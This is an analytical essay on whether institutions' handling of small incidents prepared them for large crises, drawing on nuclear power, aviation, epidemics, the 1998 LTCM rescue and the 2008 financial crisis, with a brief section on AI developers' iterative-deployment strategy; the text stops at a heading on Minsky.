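# Whether handling small incidents prepared institutions for large crises: finance, nuclear power, aviation, epidemics and AI

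## The question and the terms it needs

Banks, airlines, power plants, health ministries and the agencies that oversee them deal with small failures often and with very large ones rarely. The evidence is mixed on whether the small failures prepare them for the large ones. Ru, Yang and Zou found in *Combating the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021) that places that had experienced SARS, a severe respiratory disease, in 2003 paid attention to COVID-19 and acted against it earlier in 2020 than other places did. However, Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz reported in *This Time Is the Same* (2011) that US banks that did badly in the financial crisis of 1998 did badly again in 2007–2008.

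Handling small incidents can build an institution's capacity, meaning the staff, powers, stockpiles, rules, data and practised routines it can use in a large crisis. It can also create false confidence, where the institution feels safer after each small incident it survives but the risk of a large crisis has not fallen as much. Both can grow in the same institution at once, so a long record of well-handled incidents is weak evidence by itself of whether the institution is prepared for a large crisis.

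### A ladder of events

People use the word "incident" for anything from a bird strike to a meltdown, which causes a lot of confusion. The events can be roughly ranked by severity.

1. An incident is an unwanted event whose harm was small enough for the institution to absorb. A bird hitting an airliner is a typical one. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the reporting systems of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator.
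2. A near miss caused little or no harm but could have caused much more had one further thing gone wrong. Two aircraft that almost collide are the standard example, and the one in the National Academy of Engineering's *Understanding Accident Precursors* (2004).
3. A precursor is a small event that shares a cause with a later large one. A backup diesel generator that will not run is a candidate at any nuclear plant, because reactors need power for cooling even when the grid is down.
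4. A shock is frightening enough to force reform, yet far smaller than the worst case. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 a reactor partly melted down and released some radioactive gas. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) lists the harm as too small to measure and the result as a reinforcement of safety rules that were already tightening.
5. A catastrophe exceeds the institution's ordinary means of response. COVID-19, which killed millions, is one.

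Some of these terms overlap. "Near miss" describes how close an event came to disaster and "precursor" describes what caused it, so one event can be both. Strictly, a precursor can be identified only after the large event has happened. Regulators cannot wait for that, so they estimate probabilities. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) estimates how much a fault raised the probability of damage to a reactor's core, and counts the fault as a precursor if the increase was one in a million or more. Its entries for 2024 include a diesel generator at the Susquehanna plant that was logged as inoperable for 96 days. The threshold for a "significant" precursor is a thousand times higher. In a review of one decade, the NRC counted 138 precursors. The last significant one before that review was in 2002, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. These figures depend on risk models, so they exclude the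 risk from any path to disaster that the modellers left out.

Other specialists define precursors differently. The National Academy of Engineering's *A Note on Definitions* (2004) records that some people count only the events immediately before an accident, while others include shifts in an organisation's culture or events outside it. Finding a precursor proves less when the definition is looser. The National Academy of Engineering's *Defining and Analyzing Precursors* (2004) concedes that nearly every disaster has a precursor in some sense of the word, but adds that people have certainly dismissed or failed to recognise some that mattered. An investigator who finds a precursor after a disaster therefore still needs to ask how many similar events were not followed by a disaster.

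Whether an event is a catastrophe depends on whose capacity to respond is being considered. Long-Term Capital Management, a heavily indebted American hedge fund, lost 44% of its capital in August 1998 after Russia defaulted on its debt. The loss ruined the fund, but for the banking system it was a shock. More than ten banks put about $3.5 billion into the fund, coordinated by the Federal Reserve, and the system held. Robert Rubin, then US Treasury Secretary, called the crisis the worst in fifty years, but a worse one followed within a decade. People in the middle of a shock may have no good way to tell how much more severe a crisis can be.

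Aviation, nuclear power, finance and epidemic control all offer precedents, but the events involved differ in severity. Aviation reporting is routine. Wei and Heim count at least eight voluntary programmes at the FAA alone, for pilots, dispatchers, air traffic controllers, flight attendants, technicians and others. Three Mile Island, SARS and the 1998 financial rescue were shocks. SARS caused 8,096 probable cases and 774 deaths worldwide, according to the working-paper version of *Combating the COVID-19 pandemic* (Ru, Yang and Zou, 2020). That toll was tiny compared with COVID-19's, but it still frightened governments.

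A shock causes fear, which brings new laws, money and a public that remembers, whereas routine handling of small incidents brings data and practice, usually without headlines. So when a place did well after a shock, that is evidence that a shock can prepare people, but not yet that routinely handling small incidents can. The two are also hard to separate in practice. The NRC's programme for studying precursors looks like a model of routine handling, but the agency set it up in the summer of 1979, just after Three Mile Island, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (2004). The programme had been recommended in 1978, but it is unclear whether it would have started as soon, or at all, without the accident.

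### What "prepared" can mean

Someone who calls an institution prepared may mean that it suffers fewer catastrophes, detects them earlier, responds better or loses less, and each claim needs its own evidence.

The claim that catastrophes became rarer is the most ambitious and the hardest to support. It requires evidence that the rate of large events fell over a long period, after adjusting for the amount of flying, lending or power generation. Aviation has enough traffic to measure this. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, puts fatal accidents below one per twenty million flight hours. Most fields have far less activity to measure. Suppose catastrophes strike a field at random, once in fifty years on average. The chance of twenty years without one is about 67% if nothing has improved (e to the power −20/50) and about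 82% if institutions have halved the risk. An observer who sees twenty such years therefore learns almost nothing about whether the risk was halved.

Earlier detection is easier to measure because we can compare the date a signal appeared with the date people noticed it. Ru and colleagues used Google searches to measure early attention to COVID-19 between 20 and 31 January 2020, when most countries had no cases of their own. A fair test would also count false alarms, since an agency that treats every signal as a crisis will detect the real ones early too.

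The evidence for a better response is how quickly an institution acted and how well its measures fit the crisis, given how severe it was at that moment. For example, if two governments close schools on the same day, one with ten cases and the other with ten thousand, the first has acted at an earlier stage of its outbreak. Having a plan or passing a drill does not count as evidence.

People ultimately care about reducing losses, such as deaths, bank failures and lost money. But losses are also the hardest measure to interpret, because they depend on exposure and luck as well as preparation. A well-run hospital in the worst-hit city may lose more patients than a badly run one elsewhere. Ru and colleagues appropriately call their own evidence on the consequences of slow action "suggestive".

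One of the four can be present without the others in a single event. In Wuhan, where COVID-19 first broke out, the doctor Li Wenliang saw positive coronavirus results in SARS tests and warned fellow doctors on 30 December 2019. Officials confirmed on 20 January that the disease passed between people, and locked down the city on 23 January. Although a doctor had detected the danger early, in the country where SARS began, the lockdown came more than three weeks after his warning.

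Leaders' beliefs about their own institution's readiness do not belong on any of these lists. Fahlenbrach and colleagues quote the chief executive of Lehman Brothers, who had held the same job in 1998, as saying in March 2008, six months before the bank collapsed, "We learned a ton in '98."

### The missing comparison

Incidents prepared an institution if it did better in a large crisis than it would have done without them. The obvious way to check this is to compare it with a similar institution that had no incidents, but there almost never is one. For example, every airline has bird strikes, and when a national regulator reacts to a nuclear accident, it tends to change the rules for every plant at once, which leaves no unreformed plants to compare.

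Where the number of incidents does vary, the reasons for the variation can hide the incidents' effect. A plant may report more incidents than its neighbour because it is more dangerous or because its staff are more honest. Incidents would look harmful in the first case and like good preparation in the second, whatever their real effect. Institutions that did not last can also be missing from the data. Fahlenbrach and colleagues had to limit their study to banks that existed both in July 1998 and at the end of 2006, as would anyone asking their question, so it cannot show what banks that disappeared in between had learned.

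Even a simple before-and-after check is less common than one might expect. Drupsteen-Sint (2014), in *Improving organisational safety through better learning from incidents and accidents*, divides learning from incidents into five phases: acquiring information, investigating, planning a fix, carrying it out, and evaluating whether it worked. In the organisations she studied, the process got stuck mainly at planning and evaluation, so most of what investigators learned never led to effective improvement. She found the same gap in the research literature, which contained little empirical work on learning from incidents and little on what follows an investigation. She left the long-term effects of better learning to later research.

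SARS is a rare exception because it reached some places and spared others, which let Ru and colleagues compare 28 countries and territories that had cases with 150 that did not. The places it reached were not random, however. Countries that were close to China or traded heavily with it had more reason to worry in 2020, regardless of their experience in 2003. The researchers left out mainland China, adjusted for trade and continent, and repeated the analysis outside Asia, which reduces the problem but does not remove it. The bank study makes a weaker comparison, between banks that the 1998 crisis hurt badly and banks that it hurt less, because the crisis affected every large bank.

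### Why people ask this about AI

Some AI developers have built part of their safety strategy on the assumption that small harms prepare people for large ones. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, calls its approach iterative deployment, which means releasing AI systems in steps of growing capability so that developers and society can learn from each step. Its chief executive wrote in April 2026 that "society needs to contend with each successive level of AI capability" (Altman, in *Our principles*), though he added that this is not the company's only safety strategy. An earlier OpenAI statement, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, argues for starting early so that people can work out what they want "while the stakes are relatively low". Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*, written for the OpenAI Foundation, recalls that fires and electrocutions led to building codes, circuit breakers and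 independent testing laboratories, but he grants that AI is moving far faster than fire or electricity did. Critics reply that the practice may not carry over. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, accepts that earlier attempts teach something but doubts that they teach enough. One of his examples is the Mars Observer, a probe that NASA lost three days before it was due to enter orbit, despite experience with earlier probes. The cause was probably a fuel leak under conditions that tests on Earth could not fully reproduce. OpenAI itself calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones, in *How we think about safety and alignment*. Both sides therefore accept that some lessons carry over, but they disagree widely about how much.

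### What each kind of evidence can show

Because the ideal comparison is missing, researchers have to rely on other evidence. Theorists can work out when practice on small events should help with large ones, for instance when both have the same causes. This gives conditions to look for in a real case, but no findings about one. A case history lets a reader trace one lesson from an accident to a changed rule, and then to a later event where someone needed that rule. It can show that this kind of preparation happens, or that it failed on a particular occasion, but not how often. Historians also know the outcome before they start looking for causes.

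Comparing countries comes closest to having a control group, but the SARS comparison covers only one earlier shock and one later pandemic. Company records cover many more institutions and can show whether the firms that suffered most later changed, at least among those that survived. Researchers can use accident statistics to ask a slightly different question, whether the places and years with many small events also have many large ones. If they do not, small and large events probably have different causes, and an organisation could cut its minor accidents for years without becoming much safer from a major one.

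Only experiments let researchers randomly assign who hears about a near miss, which provides the comparison group that is otherwise missing. But the participants are individuals judging a described situation, usually within minutes and with little at stake, whereas a bank or a health ministry has committees and budgets, and may forget an incident over the years.

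## Theories of what small incidents can teach about large ones

The simplest reason to expect small incidents to prepare an institution for a large crisis is that both often have the same causes. Since the 1980s, researchers on industrial accidents have argued about how often this is true and whether organisations apply what small incidents can teach them when it is. James Reason, a British psychologist, and a group of American researchers who studied unusually safe organisations gave grounds for optimism, while the sociologist Charles Perrow and the political scientist Scott Sagan gave reasons for doubt. Larouzee (2020) recounts in *Good and bad reasons* that Reason developed his model over about ten years and that Perrow was publishing in the same debates.

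### Why learning should work

In *Human error*, Reason (2000) compares an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice is a layer of protection, such as an alarm, an automatic shutdown or a trained operator, and each has holes that keep opening, closing and moving. A single hole usually does no harm, because the next layer stops the hazard. An accident happens when holes in many layers briefly line up.

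Some holes come from what Reason calls active failures, the slips and rule violations of people at the controls. These are hard to foresee, and their effects are usually brief. Others come from latent conditions, such as understaffing or an alarm that nobody trusts, which designers and managers create and which can lie dormant for years. Latent conditions are the main reason to expect small incidents to teach about large ones. One bad alarm can contribute to many trivial incidents and eventually to a disaster, so staff who trace the trivial incidents to the alarm can replace it in time. Reason calls near misses "free lessons", but an organisation gets them only if its staff trust that they can safely report a blameless mistake.

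Gnoni and Saleh (2017) spell out the assumption behind learning from near misses in *Near-miss management systems and observability-in-depth*. They reason that a near miss has most of the causes of a full accident, so removing those causes helps to prevent the accident. This is nearly true by definition for the accident that almost happened, but it doesn't establish how many possible catastrophes would produce a near miss first.

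Reason's model is hard to refute as it stands, because an investigator can find some holes that lined up after any accident. *Hot cheese*, which proposes a replacement, reports that critics have also found the model too simple and too static. Its testable claim is that the same weaknesses lie behind small incidents and disasters. This claim would be weaker if organisations that found and fixed many small problems had major accidents as often as similar organisations that did not, or if disaster investigators kept finding causes that had never shown up in an earlier incident.

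Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Karl Weick and other American researchers, mostly at Berkeley and the University of Michigan, studied US Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic control centres and nuclear power plants that did dangerous work with few accidents. They called these high-reliability organisations. *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes Sagan's summary of their premise, that a well-designed and well-managed organisation can make up for the known weaknesses of the people in it. Such organisations cannot learn about disasters by trial and error, because the first error may be catastrophic, so they have to learn from small failures and from imagining large ones.

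*Managing the Unexpected* (Weick and Sutcliffe, 2007) summarises the findings on high-reliability organisations as five habits. Tracking small failures, distrusting simple explanations and paying close attention to front-line work help people in these organisations anticipate trouble. Maintaining the ability to recover and letting whoever knows most decide, regardless of rank, help them contain it.

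Weick and Sutcliffe's main example is an organisation that lacked the habits they recommend. In May 2000, firefighters at Bandelier National Monument in New Mexico lit a planned fire to clear 300 acres before a worse fire could start there. Four other planned fires nearby had escaped in the previous two weeks. On the first night, the crew could not put out the inner edge of the strip they had burned as a boundary. At 3 a.m. the man in charge asked for a fresh crew, and a dispatcher told him to wait for a supervisor who came in at seven. The dispatch office then refused to release a crew until he declared that the fire had escaped, which was what he was trying to prevent. The fire eventually covered 48,000 acres, destroyed 235 homes and did $1 billion of damage. Weick and Sutcliffe conclude that people should respond strongly to weak signals. However, they picked out these signals knowing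 that the fire had escaped, and they do not say how many planned fires had similar troubles but stayed under control. Responding strongly to all of those fires would have required more crews.

High-reliability theory would be hard to defend if organisations with the five habits had as many disasters as comparable ones without them. The original studies cannot test this, because the researchers chose organisations that already had good records. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) make this objection in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. They add that the organisations studied understood their technology almost completely and that it changed slowly. I think this second objection matters more for newer industries. The aircraft carriers in the studies were also at peace, so they could delay or cancel flights in bad weather with little consequence. A company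 with a new product and a deadline might adopt all five habits and benefit much less.

### Why learning may fail

Perrow developed his theory of normal accidents from the accident at Three Mile Island. His encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* applies the theory to systems with two properties. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways designers and operators did not foresee. Tight coupling means that the process leaves little slack or time, so a failure spreads before anyone can stop it. In a system with both, small failures will sooner or later combine into an accident that no one could have anticipated. Perrow calls such an accident "normal" because it is an inescapable part of the system, even if rare.

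Perrow counted four failures at Three Mile Island. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. Staff could easily have handled any one of them alone. Together, the failures left operators with misleading instrument readings, and the operators made things worse by doing what they had been trained to do. A follower of Reason could reply that fixing any one of the four would have broken this chain, but Perrow's point still holds because so many other chains are possible. A plant with 1,000 parts that can fail, for example, has 1,000 single failures to learn from and about 41 billion possible combinations of four. Nearly all of these combinations are harmless, but no plant will run long enough for them all to occur as small incidents.

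Perrow's claim covers fewer accidents than its reputation suggests. He writes that the Challenger, Bhopal, Chernobyl and Exxon Valdez disasters of the 1980s were not normal accidents in his sense, because people made large and avoidable mistakes in all of them. So even on his account, better learning might have prevented them.

Low accident rates in complex, tightly coupled industries would be evidence against Perrow's theory, and Leveson and colleagues argue that such industries already have them. Perrow puts aircraft and nuclear weapons in the most dangerous corner of his chart, yet airliners rarely crash and nobody has ever set off a nuclear weapon by accident. He ranks mining much lower, though it has killed many people. Perrow admitted that he may have judged some industries' complexity partly by how often they had accidents, which would make the theory circular.

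Wolf avoided the circularity by measuring complexity directly, scoring 36 oil refineries on their number of processes, connections and possible states (Cooke, 2003, *Learning from Incidents*). The more complex refineries tended to spill hazardous materials more often, as Perrow would predict, but injury rates did not rise significantly with complexity. Cooke suspects the reporting was unreliable, since some of the simpler refineries claimed no spills and supplied no injury data. Perrow counts the year 2000 date change as evidence against the more pessimistic uses of his theory, because many computer systems failed but the failures stayed isolated.

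Sagan doubts whether the people who should learn from incidents do so. For *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he went through formerly classified archives on American nuclear weapons and found a series of frightening close calls. Cooke lists the obstacles to learning that Sagan describes: causes are often ambiguous, investigations are political, people cover up their mistakes, and organisations keep secrets internally and from each other. Perrow's harsher summary is that learning often did not happen, and that the lessons people did draw could be counterproductive.

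The US military has long put the number of serious accidents with nuclear weapons at no more than 32, but the journalist Eric Schlosser says its list contains inaccuracies and leaves out key events (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Interview with Eric Schlosser*, 2023). Learning from accidents can be difficult even without secrecy. *The Politics of Learning from Rare Events*, a history of what four parties learned from the sinking of the ferry Estonia in 1994, criticises earlier research for assuming that everyone involved wants valid new knowledge and will share it.

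The close calls alone cannot settle whether Sagan is right. As Leveson and colleagues point out, some readers will conclude from them that the United States was lucky, and others that its defences worked well. How people responded to the close calls is better evidence. It would count against Sagan if the archives showed that officers reported close calls accurately even when the reports embarrassed them, and that commanders then removed the causes, but it would support him if the same failures kept recurring.

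### An illustrative model

A little arithmetic shows how much these disagreements matter. The model below is illustrative, with hypothetical numbers rather than measurements of any real institution.

Suppose a share s of catastrophe risk comes from causes that small incidents reveal, and an institution fixes a fraction f of those causes. If each cause carries the same risk, the fixes leave 1 − sf of the original risk. Apparent success may then encourage the institution to lend more, fly more or run its plant harder. If this multiplies its exposure by g, the remaining risk is g(1 − sf) times the original.

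Suppose the institution is very good at fixing what it finds (f = 0.9) and all its small incidents come from the causes it is working on.

| Share of risk that incidents reveal (s) | Growth in exposure (g) | Change in small incidents | Change in catastrophe risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | −90% | −72% |
| 0.1 | 1 | −90% | −9% |
| 0.8 | 1.5 | −85% | −58% |
| 0.1 | 1.5 | −85% | +37% |

If exposure stays constant, small incidents fall by 90% whether s is 0.8 or 0.1, but the risk of catastrophe falls by 72% when s is 0.8 and by only 9% when s is 0.1. Neither outsiders nor the institution's own managers can tell the two cases apart from the incident record alone. If s is 0.1 and the managers respond to their excellent record by increasing exposure by 50%, catastrophe becomes about 37% more likely than it was originally, while small incidents remain far below their old level. Managers can become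 falsely confident in this way even if no one is lazy or dishonest.

Growth in exposure by a factor of 1/(1 − sf) would cancel all the benefit. When s is 0.8, exposure has to grow to more than three and a half times its original level to do this. When s is 0.1, growth of 10% is enough, and fixing more causes barely helps because even an f of 1 would cut the risk by only a tenth.

A high f is also hard to reach. Drupsteen-Sint found that even minor problems in one phase of learning from an incident hold back all the later phases. If each of her five phases succeeds 80% of the time, only about a third of the causes get through all five, so f is about 0.33 (0.8⁵). With s at 0.8 and constant exposure, risk then falls by 26% instead of 72%.

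In these terms, Reason expects s to be large, while Perrow expects it to be small where systems are complex and tightly coupled. High-reliability researchers think good habits can make f large, but Sagan expects it to be small almost everywhere. The theories conflict less than they seem to, because an industry could easily have a high s and a low f. The "accident pyramid", an old rule of thumb that minor accidents and deaths fall together, assumes a high s.

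The model leaves out some things that would make matters worse. Fixes can introduce new risks, as when an added safety device interacts badly with the rest of a plant. A change of technology can also lower s, because the old incidents revealed weaknesses in the old design. But people sometimes learn more from an incident than its immediate cause. James Reason says the best organisations look for ways to reform the whole system instead of making a local repair, which could reduce risks that no incident had yet revealed.

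### Three tests of prevention

Each quantity in the model gives a question to ask of a real case.

Nobody can observe s directly, but investigators can use the test of shared causes to judge how large it is, by comparing the causes of past catastrophes with those in earlier incident reports. Perrow complains that no one checks the plants that had the same conditions but no accident. He also gives an example where s looks high. After the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, which killed thousands, the US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as deadly. They did not become catastrophes because other necessary conditions, such as the wind direction or a large population nearby, were missing. Preventing releases of that kind would therefore have prevented possible catastrophes on the scale of Bhopal.

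An institution passes the test of correction if someone with authority receives the reports and enforces fixes, which determines f. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, the rubber seals on its booster rockets had failed in nine earlier incidents, according to Cooke. The presidential commission concluded that neither NASA nor the company that designed the seals had responded adequately to internal warnings. The incidents had revealed the right cause, but the people in charge launched anyway. The reasons staff gave Drupsteen-Sint for such failures included lack of time, fear of the consequences and no sense of urgency. Cooke also warns that a reporting system can collapse under too many reports. A fall in the number of reports is not enough to pass the test, because it may only mean that people have stopped reporting.

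Even when engineers fix what they find, success may lead managers to take more risk, so the test of exposure measures how large g is. Each of Challenger's booster joints had a backup seal, and Leveson and colleagues write that this backup convinced managers that the shuttle would survive a cold-weather launch even if the main seal failed. In fact, the main seal's failure caused the backup to fail. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called NASA's gradual acceptance of warning signs the normalisation of deviance. The economist Hyman Minsky argued that calm periods lead banks and borrowers to take on more debt. Exposure can grow through thinner safety margins as well as through more activity, so an investigator should check both.

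If s or f is close to zero, the incidents have prevented almost nothing, however well the institution does on the other test. A large enough g can undo good results on both.

### Two tests of response

The model covers only how likely a catastrophe is. The expected loss also depends on the damage, which depends partly on the response. Perrow contrasts two dam disasters. The flood at Vaiont in Italy came without warning and, by his figure, killed 3,000 people. When the Teton dam in the United States failed, people had a few hours' warning and only a few died. The places differed in other ways, but prevention had failed at both, and the warning clearly saved lives.

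Prevention and response also differ in what they require. Preventing an accident means removing its causes, while responding to one takes equipment, people and authority, whatever the cause. An institution can therefore do well at one and badly at the other. A health ministry may be unable to stop a new virus from emerging abroad but still respond to it quickly. Excellent engineers may keep a plant free of serious accidents for decades, leaving it with an emergency team that has never faced one.

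The test of upkeep is whether capacity lasts until the crisis. Good prevention can make upkeep harder because, as Reason observes, successful outcomes rarely attract attention. A finance department can easily mistake an unused stockpile for waste. An institution that loses a tenth of its experienced staff each year without replacing them has about a third of them left after ten years. Frequent small incidents may help more with upkeep than with prevention. Gnoni and Saleh write that one purpose of near-miss reporting is to keep people alert when accidents are rare, and that benefit does not depend on the next crisis having the same cause as the incidents.

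The test of scale is whether the response still works at the size and speed of the large event. A hospital that borrows nurses from its neighbours can handle repeated local outbreaks, and its staff will trust the arrangement more after each success, but in a national epidemic the neighbours need their own nurses. Perrow describes research by the sociologist Lee Clarke on "fantasy documents", plans that organisations had extrapolated from minor incidents, such as those for evacuating Long Island after a nuclear meltdown or protecting coasts from a massive oil spill.

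Speed causes a separate difficulty, because a tightly coupled system needs fast orders from the top, while in a complex one only the people on the spot may understand what is happening. Perrow found no clear way to have both central command and local judgement. An institution can put off choosing between them for years while its incidents are small and slow. Larger incidents can also bring more uncertainty. Schulman (2021) thinks errors can be a starting point for learning in high-reliability organisations, but offers COVID-19 as a case where so much was unknown that "reliability" may not have been the right standard for judging managers.

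## Finance: the crises handled before 2008

Between 1987 and 2001, the US authorities dealt with a financial crisis every few years, and none led to a deep recession. Yet *Conclusions of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission*, published by the body Congress set up to explain the 2008 crisis, calls the main policymakers, at the Treasury and the Federal Reserve, "ill prepared" for it. This counts against the idea that handling smaller crises prepares institutions for a catastrophe.

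### Crises contained, 1987–2001

On 19 October 1987, US share prices fell by more than a fifth. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, cut short-term interest rates and encouraged financial firms to support the markets. It had handled several earlier disturbances in much the same way, and the FCIC's *Deregulation Redux* describes these responses as a template for later ones. After the investment bank Drexel Burnham Lambert failed in 1990, Wall Street firms asked Congress to widen the Fed's power to make emergency loans to companies that were not banks. Congress did so in 1991, according to the FCIC staff report *Governmental Rescues of "Too-Big-to-Fail" Financial Institutions* (2010).

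Financial crises in East Asia in 1997 and Russia in 1998 shook American markets. Technology shares began to collapse in 2000, and the attacks of 11 September 2001 closed the New York Stock Exchange for almost a week. The Fed cut its main interest rate from 6.5% to 1.75% during 2001, and that year's recession was mild.

### The rescue of Long-Term Capital Management

The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) opened in 1994. Its partners included two Nobel laureates and a former vice-chairman of the Fed's board. In a typical trade, the fund found two similar assets whose prices had drifted apart, such as corporate and government bonds, then bought the cheaper one and bet against the more expensive one. It made money if the gap narrowed. The gaps were small, so it borrowed heavily to make the profits worthwhile.

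Long-Term Capital Management did very well at first, returning about 40% a year in 1995 and 1996 and almost 20% in 1997, according to the President's Working Group on Financial Markets in *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999). At the end of 1997, the partners returned $2.7 billion to investors, which cut the fund's capital to $4.8 billion, but they kept its investments at about the same size. Its leverage, the ratio of assets to capital, was then 28 to 1, when it would have been below 20 to 1 if they had kept the money. At 28 to 1, a fall of less than 4% in the value of the assets wipes out the capital.

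On 17 August 1998, Russia devalued the rouble and stopped paying part of its debt. Investors around the world sold risky assets and bought safe ones, which widened the gaps that LTCM had expected to narrow, almost everywhere at once. The fund had spread its money over many countries but had made much the same bet in each. It lost $1.8 billion in August and had $2.3 billion left. Losses shrink a fund's capital proportionally faster than its assets, so its leverage rises as it loses money. LTCM's leverage reached 50 to 1 after August and 130 to 1 by late September, according to *A Retrospective on the Demise of Long-Term Capital Management*, by the lawyer Paul Lee on the CLS Blue Sky Blog.

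By 21 September, the fund's lenders were demanding as much collateral as they could get, and it risked defaulting two days later. Four of the most exposed firms started planning a joint rescue. On the evening of 23 September, after a rival offer for the portfolio fell through, fourteen firms agreed to put in about $3.6 billion in return for 90% of the fund. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York hosted the talks and encouraged a deal but put in no public money. A week later, the Fed's chairman, Alan Greenspan, defended the New York Fed's role to Congress as helping an orderly private adjustment (Greenspan, 1998, *Private-sector refinancing of the large hedge fund, Long-Term Capital Management*).

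LTCM estimated that if it defaulted, the 17 firms with the most at stake in its trades would lose $3–5 billion between them. Regulators told the GAO, Congress's auditors, that this would not have bankrupted the fund's major creditors (*Long-Term Capital Management*, 1999). Fed officials were more afraid of a fire sale. If dozens of firms had sold the fund's collateral at once, prices could have collapsed and some markets might have stopped working, which would have hurt investors who had never dealt with LTCM.

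The Fed also cut interest rates three times in seven weeks. Companies that could no longer borrow in the markets borrowed from commercial banks instead, and the economy avoided a slump. Greenspan compared this arrangement to a spare tyre, because banks and markets could each lend when the other could not.

### What the reviews asked for and what happened

Days before Fed officials visited the fund, Greenspan had told Congress that hedge funds "were strongly regulated by those who lend the money". The GAO found that LTCM's lenders had ignored their own rules. They trusted the partners' reputations and were competing for the fund's business after years of prosperity. Regulators had not been watching closely either. They looked at what each bank could lose after subtracting the collateral it held, and by that measure LTCM was not among any bank's largest risks. The Commodity Futures Trading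 Commission (CFTC) had received accounts in March 1998 that showed the fund's leverage and more than $1 trillion in derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price of something else), but its staff found that no rule had been broken.

The President's Working Group, which consisted of the heads of the Treasury, the Fed and the two market regulators, made eight recommendations in April 1999. The table covers its main proposals, as well as derivatives, which the group left for a later study.

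| Issue | Position in 1999 | What had happened by 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge funds | Publish risk information every quarter | Congress passed no such law. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) tried to make more fund advisers register, but a court struck down the rule in 2006. |
| Unregulated arms of investment banks | Let the SEC and CFTC demand and check more information | Congress did not grant the power. The SEC supervised the five largest investment banks from 2004, but only under a voluntary scheme. |
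| Lenders' checks on borrowers | Better standards and tests against extreme events | Regulators issued guidance in 1999. |
| Derivatives traded privately | Wait for a separate study | Congress barred most regulation in 2000, at the regulators' request. |
| Bankruptcy | Strengthen traders' right to end contracts at once when the other side fails | Congress did so in 2005. |

The Working Group named stronger measures, including capital rules for whole investment banks and direct regulation of hedge funds, but did not recommend them. The GAO wanted Congress to consider letting the SEC and CFTC set capital standards for the unregulated arms of investment banks. At four large firms, the share of assets held outside the regulated part had grown from 22% in 1994 to 41% in 1998. Greenspan declined to endorse even the weaker proposal to collect more information.

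The bankruptcy changes of 2005 also followed the LTCM case, although Lee writes on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that the derivatives law of 2000 was the only legislation to do so. Bankruptcy courts normally stop creditors from seizing assets, but lenders and traders with certain contracts can immediately sell the collateral they hold. This protects each of them but lets all of them sell at once, which was the danger in the LTCM case. The 2005 law may have increased that danger by extending the protection to more short-term loans backed by mortgages, and some of the firms that failed in 2008 relied on such loans.

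Many of the failures the FCIC found were familiar from 1999: too much borrowing, derivatives that regulators could not see, and too much trust in risk models. The new failures included reckless mortgage lending and large firms' dependence on borrowing tens of billions of dollars afresh every night. The commission rejected the claim that regulators had lacked power, because the SEC could have required the big investment banks to hold more capital and did not.

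### How success could have made things worse

According to the false-confidence argument, the earlier successes helped cause the catastrophe:

1. The authorities contained several crises at little cost to the wider economy.
2. Investors came to expect rescues, and regulators came to trust risk models and the discipline of lenders.
3. Firms therefore borrowed more and took on riskier assets.
4. The borrowing and the assets turned a fall in house prices into a financial catastrophe.

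The record supports the claim that the crises cost little to contain, at least for the United States. It is less clear that containing them made investors expect rescues. FCIC staff found that in the early 2000s some observers predicted that the Fed would support large non-banks in a major crisis. Harvey Miller, the bankruptcy lawyer for the investment bank Lehman Brothers, told the commission that hedge funds had expected the Fed to save Lehman because of what it did for LTCM. But he said this after Lehman collapsed, and he was describing other people's beliefs.

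*Relitigating 1998 at the end of 2008*, a post from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, questions whether the rescue taught this lesson. LTCM's lenders had to risk more of their own money to save it. Russia's lenders got no such rescue and lost heavily in 1998, yet many were lending Russia even more in early 2008. So letting investors lose money did not make them cautious for long either. The post suggests that the dangerous belief was that firms such as Lehman and Goldman Sachs were too important to fail, which made it seem safe to lend to them cheaply however much they had already borrowed. Letting a hedge fund fail would not have changed this belief, and might have strengthened it if the government had then rescued the fund's lenders.

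The effect of the LTCM rescue on regulators is easier to trace. The President's Working Group warned in 1999 that risk models had underestimated the chance of severe losses, so the episode should have lowered trust in them. Greenspan drew the more reassuring lesson that a varied financial system had insured against disaster. *Time* magazine put him on its cover in February 1999 with the Treasury's two most senior officials as "The Committee to Save the World". Janet Yellen, then the Fed's vice-chair, said in 2010 that successes such as the rescue may have given the authorities a false sense of confidence.

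Stanley O'Neal, Merrill Lynch's finance chief in 1998, did not feel safer after that year's crisis. He told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that a longer panic would have done irreparable harm to many firms, including his own. Yet he later ran Merrill as it built up huge holdings of mortgage securities, so even remembering a near miss did not prevent the next mistake. His case is consistent with the finding by Fahlenbrach and colleagues that banks hurt in 1998 did badly again in 2007–2008.

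Borrowing relative to capital rose only slightly, on average, at four American investment banks between 1998 and 2007. Leverage fell from 34 to 1 to about 26 to 1 at Goldman Sachs, but rose from 30 to about 32 at Merrill Lynch, from 28 to about 31 at Lehman and from 22 to about 33 at Morgan Stanley, according to the GAO for 1998 and the firms' annual reports for 2007. However, the firms had become far bigger. In 1998 no American investment bank had more than $318 billion in assets, but by 2007 three had more than $1 trillion each. The assets had also become riskier. Lehman's property loans and securities were worth more than four times its capital. The firms therefore took more risk, but low interest rates and bonuses for short-term profits also encouraged this, so it is hard to say how much of it came from confidence gained in 1998.

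### Minsky's theory and a test of it

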